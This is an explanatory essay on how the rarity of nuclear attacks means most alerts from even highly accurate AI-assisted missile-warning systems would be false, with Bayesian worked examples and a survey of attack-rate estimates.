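# The base-rate problem in AI detection of nuclear attack

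## How missile warning works and where AI enters it

Nuclear attacks are so rare that a detector takes nearly all of its readings when nobody has launched anything, so almost all of its alerts can be false even if almost all of its readings are correct.

Missile warning means detecting a launch, calculating where the missile will land, and alerting the people who could order a retaliation while they still have time to act. The United States and the Soviet Union built warning systems during the Cold War, and China has more recently built its own warning satellites and radars. Software has always done part of the job. Military planners now want to know whether machine learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from examples, would make the alerts more trustworthy.

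### From launch to the president

Marsh (1985) followed a launch through the American warning chain minute by minute in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Infrared satellites still detect launches and track missiles, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, say that the US military still relies mainly on those satellites and on radar.

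Satellites detect a launch first, because a burning rocket motor gives off a strong infrared signal. In Marsh's account, a "quick look" report flags a possible launch within about 30 seconds. A fuller report over the next minute and a half adds the probable launch point and direction of flight. A ground station processes the signal, a computer sends a message to the command posts, and operators check the data at each step.

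Radar detects the missile second, once it has climbed high enough for a beam to reach it. Stations in Greenland, England and Alaska cover missiles coming over the pole, and other radars face the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Gulf of Mexico to detect missiles launched from submarines. Two physically different kinds of sensor must report the same attack, a requirement officers call dual phenomenology. It guards against natural events that would trigger a false alarm in only one of them.

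The judgement belongs to the commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command in Colorado. Staff there telephone the sensor sites to ask whether the indication is valid, compare the object with a catalogue of everything known to be in orbit, ask about solar activity, and find out whether intelligence officers expected a test launch. Meanwhile the officers confer, at up to three levels:

- A **missile display conference** brings together the duty officers of four command posts, any of whom may call it. If the sensor sites show nothing, NORAD treats the display as a fault and traces the cause.
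- A **threat assessment conference** follows if the sites confirm the data. It adds senior officers, among them the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who can order precautions such as preparing bombers for take-off. NORAD's commander states high or low confidence, and high confidence requires confirmation from a second family of sensors.
- A **missile attack conference** brings in the president. When Marsh wrote, nobody had ever called one.

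### The minutes that remain

Decision time is the time between a usable warning and the last moment when forces could still carry out an order to retaliate. Marsh estimated that a land-based intercontinental missile flies for 25 to 30 minutes and a submarine-launched missile for 9 to 12. The table gives her estimates, in minutes, for the longest flight of each kind.

| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
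|---|---|---|
| Flight from launch to impact | 30 | 12 |
| Satellite detection and first reports | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluation as threat or no threat | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait for radar detection | 3–7 | 3–7 |
| NORAD commander's assessment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Carrying out a launch order | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| Left for the president | 14–21 | 0–3 |

The president could have less time than in these cases. A 25-minute flight takes away five minutes, and a nine-minute flight leaves none. A submarine can also fire a missile on a low, flat trajectory, so that radar detects it later.

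The table also shows the limits of what faster software could achieve. Detection, evaluation and assessment together take about three minutes, and faster software could save some of that time. The longer wait depends mostly on the positions of the missile and the radar, which software can't change.

### The terms of the problem

Detection probability is the chance that the system raises an alert when an attack is under way. A false alarm is an alert raised when there is no attack, and two measures of it are easy to confuse. The false-positive probability is the chance of a false alarm in a single decision, such as one scan of the sky, when there is no attack. The false-alarm rate is the expected number of false alarms per year. Because the system makes decisions day and night, even a tiny false-positive probability can produce a troublesome false-alarm rate.

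Anyone giving a false-alarm rate also needs to say how serious an event must be to count. Marsh followed NORAD in counting only displays that showed missiles heading for defended territory when none existed. Sennott and Crissey, whose work she reviewed, had counted every missile display conference, which gives a far larger number for the same warning system.

The base rate is the probability of an attack before anyone considers the alert. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack comes once in 1,000 years, that the system has a 99% chance of detecting it, and that the system raises one false alarm a year. From figures like these, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the probability that an alert is real.

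The last two terms describe the quality of a model. Discrimination is how well it separates attacks from everything else. Calibration is how closely the probabilities it assigns match how often the events occur. For example, one in ten of the events given a 10% probability should occur. A model can have one without the other. A program that reported the long-run base rate every day, whatever the sensors showed, would be calibrated but useless for detecting an attack. One that gave every real attack a 60% probability and everything else 50% would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated.

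An early false alarm shows why a warning system's stated confidence may be unreliable. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, citing an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, reports that on 5 October 1960 a radar station in Greenland warned NORAD of a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% probability. The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. One error doesn't prove that the system was badly calibrated, since well-calibrated warnings at 99.9% would still be wrong once in a thousand times on average. But the system was new, and nobody had enough such warnings to check the figure.

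### What AI does now, and what people propose

Missile warning has long been partly automated. Marsh's inventory includes a coastal radar that automatically detected objects and began tracking them, and others that used pattern recognition on objects in space. Older systems generally follow if-then rules that experts write by hand. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that militaries have used rule-based programs in nuclear operations for decades, and that these work well in predictable settings but often poorly in novel ones. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's American warning systems as semi-automated, in that machines detect and track objects and human operators interpret the results.

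Most uses of machine learning in missile warning are still in development or only proposed. The nearest thing to a concrete case in classification (sorting sensor returns into missiles and everything else) is software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. To reduce false tracks, it uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is likely to be a missile. Agahi also describes proposals to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and to look for odd patterns in sensor readings that indicate an equipment fault.

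The best evidence of AI's role in sensor fusion, the merging of data from many sources into one picture, is only a request to industry, and its scope is wider than nuclear warning. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to combine video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports on space and missile threats. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software should deliver results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably two, and produce "confidence-scored alerts" that could feed analysts or automated workflows. The office also wants reliable notifications about closely spaced objects when the data is degraded, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026). Marsh had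 described similar difficulties, writing that four or five missiles could look like 30 when debris was present, and that one launch could appear as two if satellite and radar placed it differently.

The same request covers displays for human operators, which is close to the third task, summarising a situation for commanders. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review had already promised new technology for information display and data analysis to support presidential decisions. *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022) points out that the passage does not mention AI, though AI would fit the description.

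Observers disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear operations. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), say that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continues, for instance in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) says that AI already supports intelligence analysis and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* uses contracting records and commanders' statements to argue that AI is starting to be used to predict launches. These accounts are compatible if AI has so far been adopted mainly in the intelligence work around the warning chain.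 Public evidence is lacking that NORAD uses a learned model when it decides whether a return is a missile.

The evidence from China is mostly research papers. Richter and Tom describe studies by researchers with ties to the Chinese military on what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, and on machine learning that combines data from several sensors into one identification. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to help tell real alarms from false ones and allow more time for decisions. The stakes are rising because, according to a December 2025 US Defense Department assessment, China's satellites and radars are meant to enable a counterstrike before an enemy's first warheads detonate.

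### What governments have promised

Official commitments concern the launch decision far more than the warning that precedes it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom cite the Chinese foreign ministry's account of this. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader text, which demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that integrate AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), 118 states voted for it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not. Washington and Moscow thus declined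 to accept a wider obligation than the one in the Biden–Xi affirmation. Their votes do not endorse machine control over launch, because the resolution covers whole systems, while the affirmation covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

No Russian counterpart to the Biden–Xi affirmation is publicly known. Russia sponsored its own resolution on AI, which a UN committee adopted in November 2026, but the text expressly excludes military uses (CNews, *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026). Russia also inherited Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which Rautenbach describes as still in use. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that the Soviet version, once switched on, monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and had lost its link to the leadership, it passed launch authority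 to an official in a protected bunker, so the final step was still left to a person.

Pressure for more comes mainly from states without nuclear weapons. In early December 2026, 75 countries at the review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control over them, as ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reported. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

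A promise to keep humans in control of the launch order does not limit the use of AI in the warning chain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what human control would mean if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI shortens the time for decisions so much that leaders cannot keep up without it. A president with three minutes to decide has little chance to re-examine the alert.

### Fewer false alarms, or more

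Supporters of AI in missile warning expect it to reduce false alarms. In a crisis, data from satellites, radars and intelligence may arrive faster than analysts can read it, and Agahi argues that software could help operators rule out spurious tracks and faulty sensors. Rautenbach adds that a program can sift the data without fear or anger. Horowitz and colleagues say that well-used automation also gives decision-makers more time by processing data faster.

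The same authors also give some of the reasons to expect the opposite. Rautenbach stresses brittleness, the tendency of a capable model to fail when its input changes slightly. In his example, graduate students in California added one or two random pixels to Atari games, and a program that had consistently won began to play badly. The example predates current models and doesn't show how often one of them would fail. His point about training data is less dated. Nobody has records of a real nuclear missile attack, and newer missiles have short test histories, so developers must simulate much of the training data. If the trainers also interpret a rival's routine activity as threatening, the model may learn to do the same.

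Horowitz and colleagues describe another risk, deliberate deception, in which an adversary feeds a neural network data that it misidentifies with high confidence. They also warn of automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine instead of using one's own judgement. Automation bias makes each false alarm more dangerous, even if it causes no additional ones.

Better equipment has increased the number of alerts before. Missile displays became more frequent in the years before 1985, and Marsh attributed the rise partly to more sensitive sensors and partly to more Soviet test launches and revised criteria for calling a conference.

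## Computing the chance that an alert is real

How much a better detector would help depends on how likely its alerts are to be real. The earlier illustrative figures (one attack per 1,000 years, 99% detection and one false alarm a year) are enough to calculate that likelihood for the running example.

The chance that an alert is real is easiest to find by counting. Over 100,000 years under those conditions, there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 100,099 alerts would be real, or about 1 in 1,000. Bayes' theorem gives the same result and shows how it changes with each of the three numbers.

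### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, which is 0.25, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, so odds of 0.25 give 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%.

An alert can come about in two ways. There may be an attack that the system detects, and the chance of that is the chance of an attack multiplied by the detection probability. Or there may be no attack and the system raises an alert anyway, and the chance of that is the chance of no attack multiplied by the false-positive probability. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that an alert is real:

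odds after the alert = (chance of attack ÷ chance of no attack) × (detection probability ÷ false-positive probability)

The first bracket is the prior odds, which are the base rate expressed as odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the alert is if there is an attack than if there is none. Textbooks usually write the theorem in terms of probabilities, with the overall chance of an alert in the denominator. That denominator is the same for attack and no attack, so it cancels out of the odds.

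Using the formula requires choosing a time window for each decision. Suppose the system decides every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year. With one attack per 1,000 years, the chance of an attack in any one window is 1 in 52.56 million. With one false alarm a year, the false-positive probability is 1 in 52,560. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.99 × 52,560, or about 52,000. Multiplying that by the prior odds gives posterior odds of 0.00099, again about 1 in 1,000.

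An alert from this system is very strong evidence of an attack, since it makes one about 52,000 times more likely. An attack is still improbable, though, because the starting odds were more than 50 million to one against.

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of the sensors that send data to American nuclear command, defines probability as a degree of belief. The base rate must also be a degree of belief, because there are no past attacks to count.

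### From single decisions to yearly rates

The length of the window, ten minutes here, does not affect the answer. If the system decided every minute instead and still raised one false alarm a year, the chance of an attack in each window and the false-positive probability would both fall to a tenth, so their ratio would stay the same.

In general, let *w* be the length of the window in years. For a short window, the chance of an attack is close to the attack rate × *w*, the false-positive probability is close to the false-alarm rate × *w*, and the chance of no attack is close to 1. Putting these into the odds formula gives:

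odds that an alert is real = (attack rate × *w* × detection probability) ÷ (false-alarm rate × *w*)

The *w* appears above and below the line, so it drops out:

**odds that an alert is real = attack rate × detection probability ÷ false-alarm rate**

For the running example, that is 0.001 × 0.99 ÷ 1, or 0.00099. The calculation requires only the two yearly rates and the detection probability, not how often the computer makes a decision.

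The shortcut depends on the window being short. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (Hair, 2012), a paper on the search for alien radio signals, sets out the conditions for a similar step. In a very short interval, the chance of an event must be proportional to the interval's length, the chance of two events must be negligible, and earlier events must not affect the chance of another. A window of a year would break the second condition. If false alarms arrive at random at an average of one a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 63%, rather than the 100% the shortcut would give, because some years have several and others none. For a ten-minute window, the error is too small to matter.

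False alarms may well break the third condition, since one faulty component can cause several in a row. Over the long run, the formula still gives the right share of alerts that are real. But an alert that comes an hour after a known equipment fault is less likely to be real than the average alert, and the formula alone doesn't account for that.

### How rare false alarms have to be

The table keeps the attack rate and the detection probability of the running example and changes only the false-alarm rate.

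| False alarms per year | Average time between false alarms | False alarms for each real alert | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 weeks | 10,100 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1 year | 1,010 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 1 | 50% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.01 | 99% |

If a system averages one false alarm a century and one real alert every thousand years, ten out of eleven of its alerts will be false. It would still seem superb to the people running it, because most of them would never see a false alarm.

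An alert is more likely real than not only when the odds are above 1, which means false alarms must be rarer than detected attacks. In the running example, that requires fewer than one false alarm in about 1,010 years. If attacks are ten times rarer than the example assumes, false alarms also have to be ten times rarer for the odds to reach 1.

Once a system detects most attacks, better detection adds little to the credibility of its alerts. Raising the detection probability from 99% to 100% moves the break-even point only from one false alarm in 1,010 years to one in 1,000. If a system detected half of all attacks but raised a false alarm only once in ten years, the odds that an alert was real would be about five times those in the running example. Few people would prefer that system, however, because it would miss the other half of attacks.

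The attack rate affects the odds as much as the false-alarm rate does. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* illustrates this with a medical test. A person picked at random is as likely to have the disease as its rate in the whole population implies, but the disease is far more common among people who arrive with a distinctive rash and a high fever. A military crisis could similarly make an attack more likely. If the attack rate rose for a few weeks to the equivalent of one attack in ten years, an alert from the system with one false alarm a year would have a 9% chance of being real. The figure of 1 in 1,000 therefore applies only while an attack is as unlikely as the example assumes, and both the attack rate and the false-alarm rate are hard to estimate.

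The probability needed to justify a response also depends on the response, so break-even is not a threshold for action. Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American notes, but people still leave the building because doing so is only a small inconvenience. An alert with a 0.1% chance of being real can justify telephoning a radar site, while even a 51% chance would be a terrible basis for firing nuclear missiles. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté‐Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies for responding to a reported missile attack on the United States and wrote that the choice depends partly on how reliable the warning is.

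### Why "99.9% accurate" misleads

Developers usually report a detector's performance per decision. Suppose a contractor offers a system that is 99.9% accurate, meaning that in quiet conditions it wrongly raises an alert in 0.1% of its decisions. If it makes one decision every ten minutes, it will raise about 53 false alarms a year, or one a week. If attacks occur on average once every 1,000 years and the system detects 99% of them, the chance that an alert is real is about 1 in 53,000.

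If the same software made a decision every minute with the same error probability, it would raise about 526 false alarms a year, but its advertised accuracy would not change. A buyer can't interpret an accuracy figure without knowing how many decisions the system makes.

A system that decides every ten minutes has to be right in 99.998% of quiet windows to raise only one false alarm a year. To reach break-even in the running example, it has to be right in 99.999998% of them, which allows about one error in 53 million decisions.

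Hair's example has the same structure. A telescope collects a million radio signals, of which ten come from another civilisation. An algorithm classifies each kind correctly 99.9% of the time. It flags nearly all ten artificial signals and about 1,000 natural ones, so only about 1% of the flagged signals are artificial. When Hair cuts the error probability to one in a million, the share rises to 92%.

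Collecting more data can lower the chance that an alert is real. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that if the number of people under surveillance grows while the number of real targets stays the same, the chance that a flagged person is a target falls towards zero. More frequent scans or extra sensors could have the same effect on missile warning if each new reading added another chance of error. But successive scans of the same patch of sky share many of their errors, so ten times as many scans need not produce ten times as many false alarms.

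A useless detector can even have a higher accuracy score than a useful one. A detector that never raises an alert would miss every attack. But if it makes one decision every ten minutes, it makes 52.56 million decisions over 1,000 years and gets only one wrong, on the day of the attack, so its accuracy is 99.999998%. The system in the running example makes about 1,000 errors in the same period, almost all of them false alarms, so its accuracy is lower, at 99.998%.

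Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the fault to the formula for accuracy, which divides the number of correct decisions by the number of all decisions. Each correct silence therefore counts as much as each detected attack. Erbacher argues that correct silences have no value in computer security, so accuracy is irrelevant there. That is too strong for missile warning, where staying silent during a tense night could matter a great deal. But his objection to counting all correct silences equally still applies, because their number depends mainly on how often the system makes a decision.

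He also found that security researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. Some mean the false-positive probability, others the share of alerts that are false, and a few the share of attacks that the system misses. When the system in the running example decides every ten minutes, these figures are 0.002%, 99.9% and 1%, and a contractor could report any of them as the false alarm rate.

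Test data can mislead in a similar way. Erbacher mentions a test set in which 40% of the cases were attacks. On such a set, 99.997% of the running example's alerts would be real, compared with 0.1% in service. The difference would come entirely from the base rate, because the detector would have the same detection and false-positive probabilities in both settings.

### Where the argument comes from

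Psychologists recognized this problem long before anyone raised it about computers. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, examined the tests that clinicians use to diagnose patients and predict their outcomes. They required a test to produce more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone. This standard is hard to meet for a rare condition, because a clinician who declares every patient healthy will almost always be right. Meehl and Rosen complained that reports on such tests "virtually never" gave the base rates, which made it hard to judge whether most of the tests met the standard.

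A medical example in Scientific American shows how most positive results from an accurate test can be false. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test detects every case but also flags 1% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, it correctly flags the one who is ill and wrongly flags about ten others, so someone who tests positive has only a 9% chance of being ill. A doctor who declared all 1,000 people healthy would make one error, compared with about ten for the test.

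*Bayes' Rule for Clinicians* (Westbury, 2010) later set out algebraic proofs to which Meehl and Rosen had only alluded. In missile warning, a detector that never sounds an alarm makes one error for every attack. A working detector makes one error for every attack it misses and one for every false alarm, so it makes fewer errors only if its false alarms are rarer than the attacks it detects, which is the break-even rule. By Meehl and Rosen's standard, a country should therefore switch off a warning system that falls below break-even, but this follows only if a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad, which hardly anyone believes.

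Axelsson (2000) brought the argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office network of a few dozen machines that produced a million log entries a day and suffered two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten entries. Grouping the log into events of ten entries gave 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, so the base rate was 1 in 50,000.

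Axelsson then varied the false-positive probability, which he calls the false alarm rate. At 1 in 100,000, the system would raise one false alarm a day. About 66% of its alarms would be real with perfect detection, and 58% with a more realistic detection probability of 70%. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day. Even if it caught both intrusions, only 2 alarms in 102, or about 2%, would be real. Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop caring about alarms long before they reached 100 a day.

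Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion-detection system more than its ability to recognise intrusions. He also advised comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than with the huge number of false alarms that could have happened. The yearly formula makes this comparison for missile warning. When Axelsson checked published test results against his requirement, several detectors had false-positive probabilities 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close to meeting it. Erbacher found little improvement two decades later.

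If a nuclear warning system makes one decision every ten minutes, an attack in the running example is about 1,000 times rarer per decision than an intrusion on Axelsson's network. By the same calculation, the false-positive probability would have to be about 1 in 100 million for two in three alerts to be real, compared with 1 in 100,000 in Axelsson's case.

Axelsson acknowledged that treating ten log entries as one event was a simplification, since different intrusions take different amounts of data to detect. Missile warning has a similar difficulty. If an attack that a satellite sees in 20 successive scans counts as one alert, a reflection of sunlight that lasts 20 scans must also count as one. Counting it 20 times would make the system seem far worse than it is. Yearly rates remove the length of the window from the calculation, but they still depend on what counts as a single event.

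He also noticed that when the detector gives no alert, there is almost never an attack, however good or bad the detector is. In the running example, the chance of an undetected attack in a ten-minute window without an alert is about 1 in 5 billion. This chance is low mostly because attacks are rare. Even with a detector that never worked, it would be only 1 in 53 million.

### The fallacy and the problem

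Hair describes the base-rate fallacy as judging a hypothesis from the evidence without considering how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. In his example, someone hears that the algorithm is wrong only 0.1% of the time and concludes that the signal is 99.9% certain to be alien, when the correct figure is 1%. In missile warning, an officer would make the same mistake by taking a 99% chance of detecting an attack for a 99% chance that an attack is under way. A figure like the 99.9% attached to the 1960 Moon alert could be misread in the same way, unless it already accounts for how rare attacks are.

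The error is common among trained people. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports that many surgeons neglected base rates to some degree when judging test results. Axelsson admits that a medical example of the effect surprised him.

The base-rate problem persists even when everyone reasons correctly. Scientific American describes the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where Welsh police used face-recognition software to scan about 170,000 fans for people they were looking for. The software flagged 2,470 people, and 2,297 of those matches were wrong. Only about 1.4% of the crowd was wrongly flagged, but just 7% of the matches were right. A police officer who knew Bayes' theorem could have predicted that most of the matches would be false, but would still have had 2,470 people to check.

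An officer who understands the running example will give each alert a 0.1% chance of being real. That is correct on average, but the officer will also give the one real alert a 0.1% chance, because nothing in the calculation distinguishes it from the thousand or so false ones. Training can stop people from believing false alarms too readily, but it doesn't help them identify the real alert.

Dismissing every alert would also be a mistake, since each one raises the probability of an attack by a factor of about 52,000. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is costly and ignoring all of them makes the detector useless. The paper analyses policies of waiting before responding. A network administrator can often wait, but by Marsh's estimates a president facing a submarine-launched missile would have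 three minutes at most.

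## Estimating how often attacks and false alarms occur

The yearly formula requires an attack rate and a false-alarm rate. Nobody has launched a nuclear missile at another country, so there are no attacks to count. Many false alarms have occurred, but governments keep most of the records secret, and analysts who have seen the same figures disagree about which events count as false alarms.

### A record of zero attacks

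The simplest estimate of the attack rate uses only the number of quiet years. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns a run of trials into a probability by adding one to the number of events and two to the number of trials:

estimated chance per year = (attacks + 1) ÷ (years + 2)

There were no attacks in the 77 years from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, to 2026. The rule gives an annual probability of 1 ÷ 79, or about 1.3%.

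The added numbers come from assuming that every yearly chance between 0 and 100% was equally plausible in 1949. If the true chance is *p*, the probability of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each quiet year makes high values of *p* less plausible. The average of *p*, weighted by those probabilities, is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2).

Laplace's starting assumption is strange because it implies even odds of an attack in the first year, and it still affects the estimate after 77 years. If an analyst in 1949 had instead given equal weight to four possible annual rates (1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%), the estimate after the same 77 years without an attack would be about 0.17% a year, roughly an eighth of Laplace's.

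The record of 77 years without an attack can't show which estimate is better, because it is good evidence only against high rates. If the chance of an attack were 4% a year, the chance of such a record would be only about 4%. At 1% a year it would be 46%, at 0.1% it would be 93%, and at 0.01% it would be 99%. The last two are almost the same, so the record hardly helps to choose between annual rates of 0.1% and 0.01%.

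### Near misses as evidence

A risk analyst can learn more from a record with no disasters by studying the near misses in it. Hellman does this for nuclear war in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, using a method from reactor and spacecraft engineering. Engineers break an accident into a chain of steps and estimate the chance of each one. The early steps often happen frequently enough to count, even if nobody has seen the final step happen.

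Hellman's example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accident until July 2000. That month, a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. An analyst could therefore have seen the danger before the crash.

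Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear war at about 1% per year, to the nearest order of magnitude, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%. He chose 1% because he finds both 10% and 0.1% implausible. At 10% per year, the world would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through the first 66 years of nuclear deterrence, counting from 1955, without a nuclear war. At 0.1%, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. Those 66 years included one crisis as grave as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which was the Cuban crisis itself. At that rate 1,000 years would bring about 15 such crises, and he doubts that all of them would end peacefully.

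The lower limit depends on how dangerous such a crisis is, and the Americans who managed the one in 1962 disagreed widely about that. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, according to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100. Fifteen crises would almost certainly lead to at least one nuclear war if each carried a one-in-three chance, but the probability would be 14% if each carried a 1% chance. At 1% per crisis, such crises would add 0.015 percentage points to the yearly risk.

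Bundy's figure may have been too low because he couldn't have known about some of the Soviet nuclear weapons in and around Cuba. Hellman points out that American officials didn't know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had nuclear weapons for use against an invasion.

It is hard to judge how close an incident came to war, even when the facts are known. According to one crew member, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his men to arm a nuclear torpedo after American destroyers dropped practice depth charges, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman considers about 25% a reasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would have been used. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites other accounts in which the submarine never came close to firing.

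For this reason, Baum and his co-authors don't estimate any probabilities, which they say would now take "considerable guesswork". Their model instead sets out 14 scenarios for the start of a nuclear war, including some in which a state deliberately strikes first and others in which it strikes because it wrongly believes that an attack on it has begun. They also list 60 historical incidents that might have led to war. Specialists disagree even about how common close calls have been. Baum and colleagues contrast one study that found many with another that found none since the Second World War.

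### Asking forecasters

Surveys don't require agreement on a method, since respondents can each weigh the evidence in their own way. Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* describes a survey in which nuclear experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate geopolitical predictions) estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Spread evenly over about 20 years, those estimates amount to 0.26% and 0.05% a year.

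A forecast for a shorter period gives a similar figure. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the prediction platform Metaculus recruited a team of its best forecasters to estimate nuclear risks. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022, which the forecasters thought similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War.

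Discussion doesn't seem to remove such differences. For *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters debate several threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic at the start, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

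No one can yet check these forecasts against events, either. A forecaster who has always put the yearly chance at 0.05% and one who has always put it at 1% have both seen no nuclear war in any year.

### Why the estimates differ, and what a tenfold error does

Each method uses a different reference class, the group of cases from which an analyst estimates how often an event occurs. Laplace's rule uses all years since 1949. Hellman's lower limit uses grave crises, of which there has been one. The Metaculus forecasters judged a particular year, when there was a war in Europe.

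Baum and colleagues use baseball to show how much the choice can matter. By 2018 the Cleveland Indians had won the World Series twice in 114 years, or 1.8% of the time, but bookmakers gave them a 17% chance that year because the team was good. Both figures are reasonable, but the first is a long-run average and the second is an estimate for a single season.

Someone who claims no knowledge of the odds still has to choose how to divide up the possibilities. In an online debate about the war in Ukraine, two participants, Peter and Josh, discussed treating all outcomes of a first nuclear use as equally likely. If the only outcomes are a contained exchange and a large war, the chance of a large war is 50%. They suggested splitting "contained" into finer cases, such as a single accident, one battlefield, one region, the whole of Ukraine, and Ukraine with its neighbours. With those five cases,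 the chance of a large war falls to 17% without any new evidence.

The estimates also count different events, and none counts exactly the events that a warning system is meant to detect. For an American system, the attack rate should cover missile attacks on the United States that begin before the United States has launched anything. It should exclude a war between India and Pakistan, which could kill 10 million people without setting off an American alert, and a war that the United States started by mistake after a false alarm. It should include a missile attack on the United States that killed fewer than 10 million people, which the survey would not count.

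At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky argued that nobody can predict a yes-or-no event such as nuclear war. He said provable methods do exist for problems with many possible outcomes, such as predicting which of 12,000 cities will suffer terrorist attacks. He also noted that Hellman and the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf could not agree on whether nuclear war has a probability. Orlitsky's argument is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for the attack rate. But an officer who treats an alert as probably false is already assuming something about that rate, and it is better to state the assumption and see how much depends on it.

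The table applies each estimate to the detector in the running example, which raises one false alarm a year. The last column gives the break-even false-alarm rate.

| Estimate | Attacks per year | Chance that an alert is real | Break-even: one false alarm in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 1949–2026 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 80 years |
| Hellman | 1% | 1% | 100 years |
| Metaculus, for 2022 | 0.35% | 0.3% | 290 years |
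| Experts in the Belfer Center survey | 0.26% | 0.25% | 390 years |
| Running example | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,010 years |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | 0.05% | 0.05% | 2,000 years |

The highest attack rate is about 25 times the lowest, but at least 98 in 100 alerts are false in every row. With one false alarm a year, a tenfold error in the attack rate changes the chance that an alert is real by a factor of about ten, but the chance stays small.

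The same error matters far more for a very good detector. Suppose false alarms came once in 1,000 years. If the attack rate were 0.1% a year, an alert would have a 50% chance of being real. That chance would be 9% if the true rate were 0.01%, and 91% if it were 1%. So as engineers reduce false alarms towards the break-even point, the chance that an alert is real depends more and more on the attack rate, which nobody can measure.

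### When an attack is no longer improbable

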